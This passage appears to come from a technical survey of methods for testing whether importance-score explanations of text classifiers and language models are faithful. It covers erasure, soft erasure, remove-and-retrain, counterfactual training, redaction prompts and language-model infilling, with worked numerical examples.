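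Soft erasure improves the scores, but from a low base. A coin toss would score 0.5, although ties count against the test and may explain some of the low scores. On one dataset of news articles, soft sufficiency did worse than the ordinary version, at 0.294 against 0.385. Zhao and Aletras suggest that soft erasure helps because it avoids removing whole words and so shifts the distribution less, although a half-erased embedding doesn't correspond to any word in the vocabulary. But soft erasure also uses the full range of importance scores, while the ordinary tests use only a set of top words, and this difference alone could account for the gain.

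Soft erasure also has a flaw. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a version for language models in which the random draw keeps or zeroes a word's entire embedding. In this version, an explanation with higher scores overall keeps more words, whether or not it ranks them well. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random importance scores beat all six established methods on soft sufficiency, where higher is better. The random scores kept 80 words on average and achieved 0.132, while DeepLIFT, one of the six, kept 20 words and achieved 0.087.

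The remedy is to raise every importance score to a power α, chosen so that all explanations keep the same share of words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 average 0.5, and squaring them lowers the average to about 0.34. With this correction, random scores came last for sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, another family of language models, but they still beat some established methods for comprehensiveness. The correction equalises the amount of text kept, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered embeddings may still differ from those of natural text. This version also relies on the zero embeddings that did so badly with BERT.

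### Language models without nouns

More recent evidence makes it harder to use accuracy to measure how odd an edited text is. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed whole classes of words from the questions they gave to eight large language models. They were studying why models do well on damaged text, not testing explanations. Four of the models have public weights (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3), and the other four (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7) ran on a hosted service.

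Two of their datasets contain sentence pairs like those in SNLI. In MNLI, annotators wrote a hypothesis for each premise and label. In ANLI, they wrote hypotheses intended to fool strong models. To compare models that start from different levels, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate the share of above-chance performance that survives:

R = 100 · (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is accuracy on the intact text, s_pert is accuracy on the damaged text, and c is the accuracy of guessing, which is 33.3 per cent with three labels. Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9 per cent on intact MNLI and, after a correction described below, 68.5 per cent without nouns. Its R is therefore 100 × 35.2 / 55.6, or 63. An R of 100 means no loss of accuracy, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing.

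Removing nouns also pushed many models towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52 per cent of the intact MNLI items and to 87 per cent of those without nouns. For Muse Glimmer 30B, the share rose from 63 to 96 per cent. The OLMo models changed much less, with the larger one's share rising from 38 to 44 per cent. A model that gives nearly every item the same answer loses accuracy even if its probabilities still distinguish the items.

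Recentring corrects for this. For each kind of damage, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis average each possible answer's score over all items, subtract that average from the answer's score on each item, and then pick the highest-scoring answer. An invented example with two answers shows the effect. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so they are negative, and values closer to zero are higher.

| | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Raw answer | "Yes" recentred | "No" recentred | New answer |
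|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | yes | 0.1 | −0.3 | yes |
| Pair 2 | −0.4 | −1.1 | yes | −0.1 | 0.3 | no |
| Average | −0.3 | −1.4 | | | | |

The model leans towards "yes" for both pairs, but less strongly for the second. Recentring removes the shared leaning and keeps the difference between the pairs, without using the correct labels.

On MNLI without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro retained 22 per cent of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy and 49 per cent after recentring. Answer bias therefore accounted for 27 of the 78 percentage points lost by raw accuracy, and the other 51 remained after the correction. Recentring made little difference for Qwen3.8-27B on the first part of ANLI, where accuracy fell by about 32 points without it and 33 with it.

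### Bias or a sensible default

Researchers had seen a similar bias in image classifiers. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes networks that seemed to base their predictions on the pattern of masked patches rather than the visible parts of the picture. In a medical example from Sridhar and colleagues, masking irrelevant parts of a brain scan changes a correct diagnosis of "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible.

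They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on erased and on intact inputs. If pₖ is the share of predictions for class k on erased inputs and qₖ is the share on intact ones, the bias is the sum over classes of pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ). For a model that splits its predictions 50/50 between two classes on intact inputs but 90/10 on erased ones, the bias is 0.9 ln(1.8) + 0.1 ln(0.2), or about 0.37. The bias is 0 if the shares are the same on both.

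Their remedy, like recentring, adjusts only the model's output scores. It fits a small linear correction so that predictions on erased inputs match those on intact inputs as closely as possible. They take its success as a sign that the bias is often superficial.

A shift towards one answer may, however, be a sensible response to lost information. Someone who reads two sentences without nouns often cannot tell what either is about, so "neither entails nor contradicts" is a reasonable reply. It may be equally reasonable for a model to give that reply to most pairs, but recentring would still treat the shift as bias. The brain scan is a clearer case of a fault, because the evidence for the original answer was still there.

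Recentred accuracy measures how much information the model's scores still carry, while a flip test records the answer the model gives. A tester who counts flips on text without nouns will therefore include flips caused by answer bias, even if recentring would have reversed them.

### Cues that survive the erasure

Even after the correction for bias, the results differed greatly between datasets. The table gives the share of above-chance performance that remained after nouns were removed, with the ANLI figures averaged over its three parts.

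| System | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly retained between 36 and 72 per cent on MNLI but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, did not follow this pattern. However, it is only one model, and its figures come from 400 items per task and were not recentred because the service returned no answer scores.

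MNLI and ANLI lost their nouns in the same way, so odd text alone does not readily explain the gap between them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute it to shortcuts, superficial cues that predict the label. MNLI's annotators often wrote contradictions by adding words such as "not" or "never", and removing nouns leaves these words in place. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses labelled 54.3 per cent of MNLI items correctly but no more than 43.1 per cent in any part of ANLI.

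If models rely on such cues, removing nouns should hurt performance less on the items that this classifier gets right. This was true for Qwen3.8-27B and both OLMo models. For OLMo 3 32B, performance fell 7.5 points less on those items than on the others. The advantage reversed when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and "never". The hosted models did not show this pattern consistently on MNLI, and GPT-4o showed the opposite when nouns were removed.

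Memorisation could also explain the result, since MNLI is old and its items may have been in the models' training data. To rule this out, the researchers had two other language models write new hypotheses for sentences from recent Wikipedia pages, and volunteers checked the labels. The final set had 368 items, including 168 in MNLI's style and 148 written to avoid its cues. When the nouns were removed, all eight models retained more on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75 per cent) than on the others (37 to 57 per cent). When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested retained less on the MNLI-style items than on the others.

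This is good evidence for shortcuts, because no model could have memorised the items and the reversal follows the cue words. But the set is small, and most items had a single annotator. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues.

Information that survives deletion can also come from the model's training. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages. When the passages were removed, five models kept 64 to 89 per cent of their above-chance performance on yes/no questions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured performance by how well the scores separated "yes" from "no" items, which a general preference for one answer does not affect. The most likely reason for the result is that the models had learned much of the biology in training.

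### What accuracy reveals about oddness

Accuracy after erasure depends on how much information was removed, how strongly the model favours one answer, and which remaining cues or knowledge it can use. Odd text can contribute to the drop in accuracy, but the size of the drop does not measure how odd the text is. A model may classify a very strange fragment correctly because it still contains "never", and misclassify "The film was good" because a tester deleted "not" from the original sentence.

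When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed determiners, such as "the" and "a", the six models with answer scores retained 91 to 93 per cent on MNLI and 91 to 95 per cent on ANLI. Missing determiners make a sentence ungrammatical, so broken grammar of this sort evidently reduces accuracy only slightly. But text without determiners resembles newspaper headlines, which are common in language models' training data. The result therefore doesn't show that the stranger text left by removing nouns would have as little effect through its strangeness alone.

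As with Hooker and colleagues' photographs, retraining gives a rough estimate of how much of the accuracy drop comes from unfamiliar inputs. In the same work, removing the nouns from MNLI test items lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 87.8 to 72.8 per cent. A copy trained on noun-less text reached 77.7 per cent on those items, recovering about a third of the loss. Including five noun-less examples in a language model's prompt did not consistently help more than including five intact ones.

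Scores for explanations can similarly change with the data. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT on one collection of reviews and tested it on others. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness often improved on the unfamiliar collections, even for random importance scores. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, random importance scores had a sufficiency of 0.23 on Yelp and 0.41 on film reviews (higher is better). The random scores had not become more faithful, so the improvement must have come from the model's response to the new data.

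These problems affect Hase and colleagues' comparison less than they affect a single accuracy figure, because every method erased the same words from the same texts and so left much the same cues. Answer bias could still differ between methods. If zero embeddings push BERT towards "positive" more strongly than MASK does, part of the 10.45-point gap is a shift in preference that recentring would remove. The comparison supports choosing MASK or blocked attention for BERT and RoBERTa, but it does not show how far the input remains from natural text under either method.

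## Preparing the model for deleted or masked text

Text with words erased is unlike the text the model was trained on, whichever method the tester uses to erase them. Another remedy is to keep the same edits but train the model on erased text before the test, so that the test inputs resemble its training data.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built their experiment with damaged photographs into a procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". To evaluate a method of computing importance scores, they take these steps:

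1. Compute the scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new classifiers from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after replacing the same share of pixels at random.

A good method should make accuracy fall further than random removal does. On three collections of photographs, three popular methods based on gradients did worse than random removal at every level of removal. These methods had appeared to work without retraining because accuracy fell steeply for all three. Two other methods, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, far outperformed random removal. Both compute scores for 15 noisy copies of an image. VarGrad then takes the variance of those scores, while SmoothGrad-Squared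 averages their squares.

If accuracy falls after retraining, the erased pixels very probably held information the original classifier used. If accuracy stays high, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels held the same information, and ROAR alone may not distinguish between these two cases.

### Repeated evidence

Text often contains several words that support the same prediction. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an explanation correctly ranks "great" first, and the tester masks that word throughout the dataset and retrains, the new classifier can rely on "liked" instead. Accuracy then hardly changes, so the correct explanation gets a poor result.

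Their remedy, Recursive ROAR, masks another 10 per cent of the words in each round, then recomputes the importance scores with the retrained model. "Liked" should now rank first, so the next round masks it too. Masking one word at a time would catch more repetition but require retraining for every word. They use the MASK symbol instead of deleting words because a classifier can use the length of a text as a clue.

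Madsen and colleagues first tested Recursive ROAR on Hooker and colleagues' artificial 16-feature data, using a linear model's weights as the importance scores. It gave the same curve as removing features in the known correct order, while ordinary ROAR did worse. They then compared four scoring methods on eight text datasets, using RoBERTa and an older type of network. On medical records that averaged more than 2,000 words and repeated much of their content, gradient scores beat random masking only under the recursive version. No scoring method was best on every dataset and model.

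To reduce each curve to one number, they take the area between the random curve and the explanation's curve. They divide it by the area for an ideal explanation, which would bring performance straight down to its level on fully masked text. Suppose that level is 50 per cent, and that masking a quarter, half and three-quarters of the words gives these results:

| Share masked | Accuracy, random words | Accuracy, top-ranked words | Gap | Largest possible gap |
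|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85 | 75 | 10 | 35 |
| 50% | 75 | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| 75% | 65 | 55 | 10 | 15 |

The gaps add up to 35 out of a possible 75, so the explanation scores 47 per cent. A negative score would mean it did worse than random masking.

### Which model the result describes

Recomputing the scores deals with repetition, but every accuracy figure still comes from a new model. ROAR therefore measures how much information a scoring method removes from a dataset, based on the accuracy of models of a certain design, but a lender who has to explain a refusal needs to know about the model that made it. Hase and colleagues point out that ROAR evaluates large sets of explanations together, so it cannot test the explanation of a single prediction. It also requires a lot of computation because it needs an explanation for every training text and new models at every level of masking.

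Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) add in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that retraining leaks the correct label. The label could leak through the positions of the masks, for example. If the words chosen by the scores tend to come late in positive reviews and early in negative ones, the retrained model can learn the label from where the masks are. Its accuracy then stays high, so the explanation looks worse than it is.

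Training on random erasures keeps a model from learning to infer the label from the pattern of gaps, because random gaps carry no information about the label. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, a separate evaluator that learns to predict labels from partly erased inputs and then scores the features that an explanation keeps. They used it to detect methods that encode the answer in their choice of features instead of finding the evidence. A single evaluator can score many explanations without retraining. But it may rely on different features from the model that made the predictions, so Hase and colleagues object that its results may not show whether an explanation is faithful to that model.

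### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues instead train the model under test on erased text from the start. Their method, counterfactual training, changes what happens to each batch of labelled texts:

1. For each text, draw the share of tokens to keep at random from 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent.
2. Choose that share of tokens at random and erase the others.
3. Give the erased copy the same label as the original.
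4. Train on the originals and the copies together, which doubles the batch.

Words are erased at random because computing a real explanation can take hundreds or thousands of model runs, far too many to repeat throughout training.

The third step keeps a text's original label even when the remaining words don't support it. For example, "The film was slow but moving" could shrink to "was" and keep the label "positive". Because negative reviews also shrink to "was", the model can keep its training error low only by giving that fragment a probability of "positive" close to the share of positive reviews among the texts that produced it. Its prediction for the fragment then comes from the data instead of mostly from its starting weights. In effect, the model learns to make the best prediction from the remaining words, which the conditional version of Shapley values also requires.

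BERT's ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The largest loss was 1.46 points, on questions about clinical trials, and accuracy rose very slightly on one dataset. On SNLI, accuracy on randomly erased text improved by up to 22.9 points, although this measure reflects more than the model's familiarity with such text.

Explanations usually scored worse on the new models. Hase and colleagues included random search as a simple baseline. It tries random sets of words in up to 1,000 runs and keeps the set with the best score. Its comprehensiveness score fell on every dataset. The largest fall was 24.16 points, from 55.78 to 31.62, on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. (Scores are in percentage points, so 55.78 means a drop of 0.5578 in the model's confidence.) Random search's sufficiency score worsened by 16.92 points on SNLI but changed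 little on most other datasets.

Hase and colleagues infer that unprepared models' extreme confidence on some fragments inflated the earlier scores. This is plausible, especially for a baseline that keeps the most extreme result of many tries. But training a model on half-erased text may also make it depend less on any particular word, which would lower its comprehensiveness scores even if the old ones had been accurate. The comparison does not show how much each cause contributed to the drop.

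### A reversal on SNLI

Counterfactual training can also change which explanation method wins. LIME erases random sets of words, fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities and uses its weights as importance scores. Anchors searches for a small set of words that almost always preserves the prediction when the rest of the text varies. Hase and colleagues obtained these sufficiency scores on SNLI, where lower is better:

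| Method | Standard BERT | Counterfactually trained BERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| Better method | Anchors, by 8.07 | LIME, by 3.88 |

If the model's original confidence averaged 0.95, the words chosen by Anchors would preserve a confidence of about 0.83 on the standard model, and those chosen by LIME about 0.75. On the counterfactually trained model, Anchors' words would preserve about 0.64 and LIME's about 0.68. These differences between the methods are unlikely to be due to chance, since their 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap for either model.

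Anchors selects words that keep the prediction the same, so it may have benefited from fragments to which the standard model gave confident answers for no good reason. After the model was trained to respond properly to fragments, there would have been fewer of these. This account fits the numbers, but Hase and colleagues computed new explanations for the new models, so the chosen words may have changed as well as the model's response to them.

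The reversal was also limited to one dataset. On the other five, LIME had the better sufficiency score both before and after counterfactual training, and on SNLI it kept its large lead in comprehensiveness.

The two columns describe different models, so the second does not correct the first. A company that deploys the standard BERT learns little about that model's explanations from tests on the counterfactually trained one. Counterfactual training therefore helps most when the company deploys the model trained that way. Hase and colleagues recommend such models for their social alignment, because their explanations depend more on what the model learned from data and less on its design and random starting weights. They warn against preferring a standard model merely because its explanations score better.

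### Checking that masked text has become familiar

Hase and colleagues' erased copies keep at most half of each text, whereas a comprehensiveness test often keeps 80 to 95 per cent. Madsen and colleagues cover the whole range by masking half of every batch at a rate drawn from between 0 and 100 per cent and leaving the other half intact. They call the result an inherently faithfulness-measurable model because a tester can mask its input without training another model.

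They fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa in this way on 16 datasets and found no loss of performance on intact text. Training took about twice as many passes through the data. On two artificial question-answering datasets, the larger model failed to converge in as many as three of five runs.

One of their checks masks every word in a text. This leaves only the text's length, so a well-prepared classifier should do at least as well as one that always gives the most common label. RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, while the prepared models did at least as well. RoBERTa's failure also shows that models do not always respond to unfamiliar text with the cautious default guess that Kang and colleagues often observed.

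A statistical test called MaSF covers the other levels of masking, where there is no obvious target for accuracy. It records the model's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then measures how extreme the activations are for a test text masked according to an explanation. The result is a p-value, the chance of activations at least that extreme if the text came from the same distribution as the validation texts.

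They combine the p-values using Simes' rule to get one result for a whole test set. The rule sorts the n values from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th by n/i, and takes the smallest product. For three texts with p-values of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.60, the products are 0.03, 0.30 and 0.60, so the combined value is 0.03. The set would count as out-of-distribution because this is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

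Masked texts passed the test consistently only with the new form of training. On BoolQ, a model with ordinary fine-tuning also passed, perhaps because the training set was too small to make it forget the MASK symbol from pretraining. Even with the new training, fully masked texts failed on a few datasets, although the model classified them as well as it could. Madsen and colleagues attribute these failures to the test, because its validation texts included very few that were fully masked.

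Passing the MaSF test means only that there is no evidence that the text is out-of-distribution, not that it is proven to be in-distribution. The test also compares the text with randomly masked text rather than natural text. It cannot rule out that the model has learned one way of handling complete reviews and another for masked ones. Both kinds of text would then be in-distribution, but a test on masked reviews would reveal little about how the model handles complete ones.

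With the model prepared, Madsen and colleagues follow the steps of Recursive ROAR without the retraining. On SST-2, gradient scores reached 40.4 per cent of the ideal area, compared with 26.1 per cent under Recursive ROAR. They caution that the comparison is imperfect because the models differ and retraining leaks labels. Explanations that work by masking did much better. Leave-one-out, which masks each word in turn and records the change, scored 171.3 per cent, and a search for the most damaging order of masking scored 187.3 per cent.

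Scores can exceed 100 per cent because these methods distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Masking only the words of praise in a mixed review leaves the complaints, which can lead the model to the wrong answer and reduce accuracy below its level on fully masked text. The scores are also high partly because leave-one-out uses the same kind of edit as the test, and the search optimises the test's result.

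### Announcing the redaction in the prompt

These methods require access to a model's training, which users of a company's chat service do not have. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) try to prepare the model through the prompt instead. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all now several generations old.

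The model first classifies a text, then lists the words that it identifies as together necessary to determine the answer. The tester replaces those words with "[REDACTED]" and submits the text in a new conversation, without the model's earlier answer. In the prompt, the tester warns that the text may contain "[REDACTED]" and offers "unknown" as an answer alongside "positive", "negative" and "neutral". The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text.

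The "unknown" option matters because chat models often do not choose a label readily when information is missing. If they had to choose, some would guess the original answer, and a correct explanation would fail the test. The tester uses the same prompt for the intact text, so a different answer cannot be due to the prompt's wording alone.

Madsen and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B was about equally accurate with the warning, without it, and with "[REMOVED]" as the marker. They offer this as some evidence that the marked text is not too strange for the models. But the texts in that comparison were intact, so it shows only that the warning doesn't hurt accuracy.

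They also asked models to redact the text themselves, reasoning that text a model has written must be in-distribution for it. For Llama 2 70B, the results closely matched those from redaction by the tester. The argument is weak because the model wrote the marker only to follow the prompt, and the same marker appears in both versions, so it could distort both results equally. The results also didn't match for every model. On film reviews, Mistral did far better than the others when it listed words, but Falcon 40B did best when the models made the redactions.

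Finally, they note that every kind of prompt worked well on at least one dataset, which suggests that the models understood each kind. They acknowledge that nobody can fully verify this.

The warning may create a new confound by leading the model to treat the marker as a sign that something essential is missing. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to "The film was slow but [REDACTED]". The cause may be the loss of the only word of praise, or it may be the marker. If the model also answers "unknown" to "The [REDACTED] was slow but moving", which keeps the word of praise, the marker is the more likely cause.

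Later work has reused the wording without testing it. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (August 2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, copy both the warning and the "unknown" option, but their test has the model rewrite its own explanation to support another answer, without redacting any text. A second test in the study averages three scores, one of which involves redaction: it removes five keywords that the model named as important and allows the answer "insufficient". The two tests gave different results for roughly half of the explanations. This does not show that redaction distorted the second test's results, because redaction supplies only a third of the average and only the top quarter of averages count as faithful. If the first test passed 60 per cent of explanations and the two tests were unrelated, their results would differ for 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.60, or 55 per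 cent, of explanations.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) provide more useful evidence in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, although their aim was to train Tulu 2, a chat model based on Llama 2, to name the words that influence its predictions. To build the training examples, they replaced each word of a short message in turn with "[REDACTED]" and picked the one whose replacement lowered the model's confidence most. In a sample of 1,000 messages, replacing that word flipped the predicted sentiment for 34 per cent of messages with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30 per cent with the 13-billion-parameter model.

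These figures put an upper limit on how often one "[REDACTED]" marker could cause a flip. When the only answers are positive and negative, masking the word that lowers confidence most will flip the prediction if masking any single word would. So in about two-thirds of the messages, no single marker was enough to change the answer. The remaining third may include flips caused by the marker itself. Doi and colleagues also replaced the same words with real ones that suited the opposite label. This flipped 33 per cent of predictions for the smaller model and 44 per cent for the larger, so many of the chosen words probably mattered for their content. The limit applies to one marker in a short message, whereas masking ten important words listed by a model leaves at least ten markers in the text.

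## Filling gaps with a language model

Infilling replaces the removed word, so the tester doesn't need to prepare the model for gaps by training it on masked text or warning it about redactions. A second model proposes words that fit the context. The tester runs the classifier on each completed text and uses the average of those predictions as the classifier's prediction without the original word.

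### Averaging over likely words

The idea came to text from work on images. Earlier methods for hiding part of a photograph from a classifier blurred the region or filled it with noise or the average colour, which produced pictures unlike any in the training data. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) instead used a generative model to fill the region with plausible content, given the visible part.

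Two teams brought this approach to text in 2020. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, and Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, both used BERT as the infiller because of its pretraining on masked words. Their methods, input marginalisation and occlusion with language modelling, estimate the same quantity:

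p(y | rest) = Σ p(y | infilled text) × p(infill | rest)

Here y is the predicted label, "rest" is the text without the word in question, and the sum runs over all candidate words. The classifier supplies the first factor and the infiller supplies the second. The word's importance is the classifier's original confidence minus this average:

importance = p(y | full text) − p(y | rest)

Harbecke and Alt use this difference directly. Kim and colleagues first convert both probabilities to log odds, log₂(p/(1 − p)), which magnifies differences between probabilities near 0 or near 1.

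Suppose the tester wants the importance of "moving" in "The film was slow but moving", which the classifier rates 0.90 positive. The infiller proposes four words for the gap:

| Infill | Infiller's probability | Classifier's probability of "positive" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| beautiful | 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.276 |
| dull | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| boring | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
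| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.676 |

The importance of "moving" is 0.90 − 0.676 = 0.224, compared with 0.55 under deletion. In log odds, these are 2.11 and 4.06.

### What infilling corrects

Harbecke and Alt illustrate why a language model should fill the gaps with the example of a classifier that rates every ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but deleting almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and flips the rating, so almost every word looks important. Deleting words from a negative review doesn't change the rating, so no word looks important. Replacing "masterpiece" with an infill such as "classic" or "failure" keeps the sentence grammatical and avoids both errors.

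In a real example from Kim and colleagues, a classifier rated "It's also, clearly, great fun" 0.979 positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowered the rating to 0.890, as if the comma were evidence of a good film. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gave 0.457, but BERT assigned "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it lowers the probability-weighted average by about 0.001.

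They also averaged the scores of words that human annotators had tagged as neutral, which came to 0.053 with infilling and 0.175 with the padding symbol. The lower score may not be an improvement, because human tags measure plausibility, and a method that gives low scores to all predictable words would also do well on this test.

Chang and colleagues searched each photograph for the smallest region that preserved the classifier's label when they replaced the rest with other content. To score the region, they drew a box around it, took the logarithm of the box's share of the picture, and subtracted the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the cropped box. Lower scores are better, and a box that covers half the picture with a confidence of 0.5 scores 0. Over 50,000 photographs, the strongest generative model scored −0.021, while noise, blur and average colour scored between 0.728 and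 0.836. The generative model was worse at locating the labelled object, with an error rate of 57.0 per cent against 50.8 to 53.1 per cent for the other three. Chang and colleagues argue that the region a classifier needs may be much smaller than the object.

### When the context gives the word away

The importance of "moving" fell only partly because infilling avoids a broken sentence. It also fell because 70 per cent of the infiller's probability went to words that restored the praise the test was meant to remove. Each infill contributes its probability times the drop in confidence it causes. "Dull" contributes 0.150 and "boring" 0.080, but "beautiful" contributes −0.006, and "moving" contributes nothing because it restores the original review.

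If the language model filling the gap gives the original word a probability of p, the word's importance cannot exceed 1 − p, however heavily the classifier relies on it. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Double Trouble* with the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so its importance could be at most 0.0003. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero even when the researchers replaced the classifier's final layer with random weights, which they did three times.

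Words that a language model can predict from context are common. BERT's top prediction matched the original word 49 per cent of the time in film reviews, 59 per cent in SNLI's sentence pairs and 65 per cent in MultiRC, a reading test with long passages. When it matched, BERT's average probability for the word was above 0.81. An explanation that correctly identifies a predictable word will therefore tend to fail a test based on infilling.

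A predictable word can get a low score because it adds no information to the rest of the text, even if the classifier relies on it, which makes the score misleading as an explanation of the classifier. In the earlier example of a lender whose model looks only at home ownership, every owner also has home insurance. An infiller given the insurance always restores the ownership, so ownership gets an importance of zero. Insurance also gets zero because the model ignores it. Neither feature appears to matter, although ownership alone decided the outcome. Classifiers trained on masked text have a similar weakness, since they may also infer the missing word from "hot air MASK".

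One repair is to leave the original word out of the average, which works when the other infills are plausible. The three alternatives to "moving" are all plausible. They average 0.527, and using only them raises the importance to 0.373. But for "hot", Pham and colleagues point out that the remaining candidates have almost no probability, so using them would bring back the unnatural text that infilling was meant to avoid.

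Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, propose replacements, called knockoffs, that follow the data distribution but are as weakly correlated with the original as possible. They tested knockoffs on images of handwritten digits. A knockoff must relate to its context exactly as the original does, so if the context fully determines the original, the two must be identical. The method therefore cannot help with the most predictable words.

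### Infills that carry opposite evidence

Infilling can also raise a word's importance score. In an example from Harbecke and Alt, RoBERTa correctly classified "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Deleting "forced" made little difference, presumably because "condescending" was enough. Replacing it with "cold", one of BERT's infills, also left the classifier almost certain that the review was negative. But two other infills, "warm" and "beautiful", cut the probability of "negative" to 0.0007 and 0.00014, so "forced" received a high score.

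Much of that score comes from the praise the infiller added, not from the loss of "forced". Deletion measures what happens when a word is absent, while infilling measures what happens when the author writes something else. Calling a word important could refer to either effect, and a word can have one without the other.

The most importance a word can receive also depends on what the infiller predicts in its place. Suppose the review had been "The film was slow but dull", which the classifier rates 0.85 negative. The context is the same, so the infills still average 0.676 positive, or 0.324 negative. "Dull" then has an importance of 0.85 − 0.324 = 0.526, more than twice that of "moving", mainly because the infiller tends to fill in praise after "slow but". *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with erasure. Two sentences that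 differ only in the erased word become identical, so the classifier's rating of the shared context determines which explanation fails.

Harbecke and Alt also calculate the standard deviation of the predictions across infills. In the film example it is about 0.36, which shows that the final position matters a great deal, although the average partly hides this. But the standard deviation would be the same whichever word the author had written there, so it cannot be used to test a claim about "moving".

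Across whole datasets, the correlation between a word's importance under infilling and its importance under deletion averaged 0.60 on MNLI, 0.52 on SST-2 and only 0.25 on CoLA. The CoLA classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and deletion damages grammaticality, so form and content cannot be separated on that task. The correlations show that the choice of method affects the importance scores, but they don't show which method is right.

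### The infiller's habits and the cost

An infiller's predictions depend on its own training. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, its predictions for the gaps changed. In their examples, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. The classifier had not changed, so the earlier scores partly reflected BERT's poor fit to reviews. Harbecke and Alt add that an infiller can write grammatical text that makes no sense for the task.

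Infilling also takes a lot of computation. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and the full sum needs one classifier run for each. Kim and colleagues ignored candidates with a probability below 0.00001, which left 791 on average and gave almost identical scores. A review of 20 tokens would still need about 15,800 runs, compared with 20 for deletion. Pham and colleagues used only the ten most likely words, which would reduce the 15,800 runs to 200. The number of combinations multiplies with each additional missing word, so two gaps with 791 candidates each have more than 600,000 pairs.

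### Tests that share an edit with the explanation

Kim and colleagues checked their scores by replacing the highest-scoring words one by one with words sampled from BERT, up to 20 per cent of each text. They measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence, which should be small if the scores picked out the right words. On 700 film reviews, the area was 0.4972 for infilling, 0.5170 for an unknown-word symbol and 0.5284 for the padding symbol.

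The test and the winning method both used BERT to replace words. Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison on SST-2 with scores obtained by plain deletion, and ran the test with each kind of edit:

| Edit used in the test | Area for infilling scores | Area for deletion scores |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Replacement by BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |

Each method ranked first when the test used that method's own edit. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias because they must also use a replacement function.

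Pham and colleagues then ran the remove-and-retrain test, ROAR. Deleting 10 per cent of words according to deletion scores lowered accuracy to 74.59 per cent, compared with 76.22 per cent for infilling scores, a small but statistically significant advantage for deletion. Five other comparisons, with more words removed or with BERT replacing them, showed no significant difference. Deleting 10 per cent of words at random left accuracy at 89.22 per cent, so both methods found informative words. ROAR is itself flawed, but these results don't support preferring infilling for single words.

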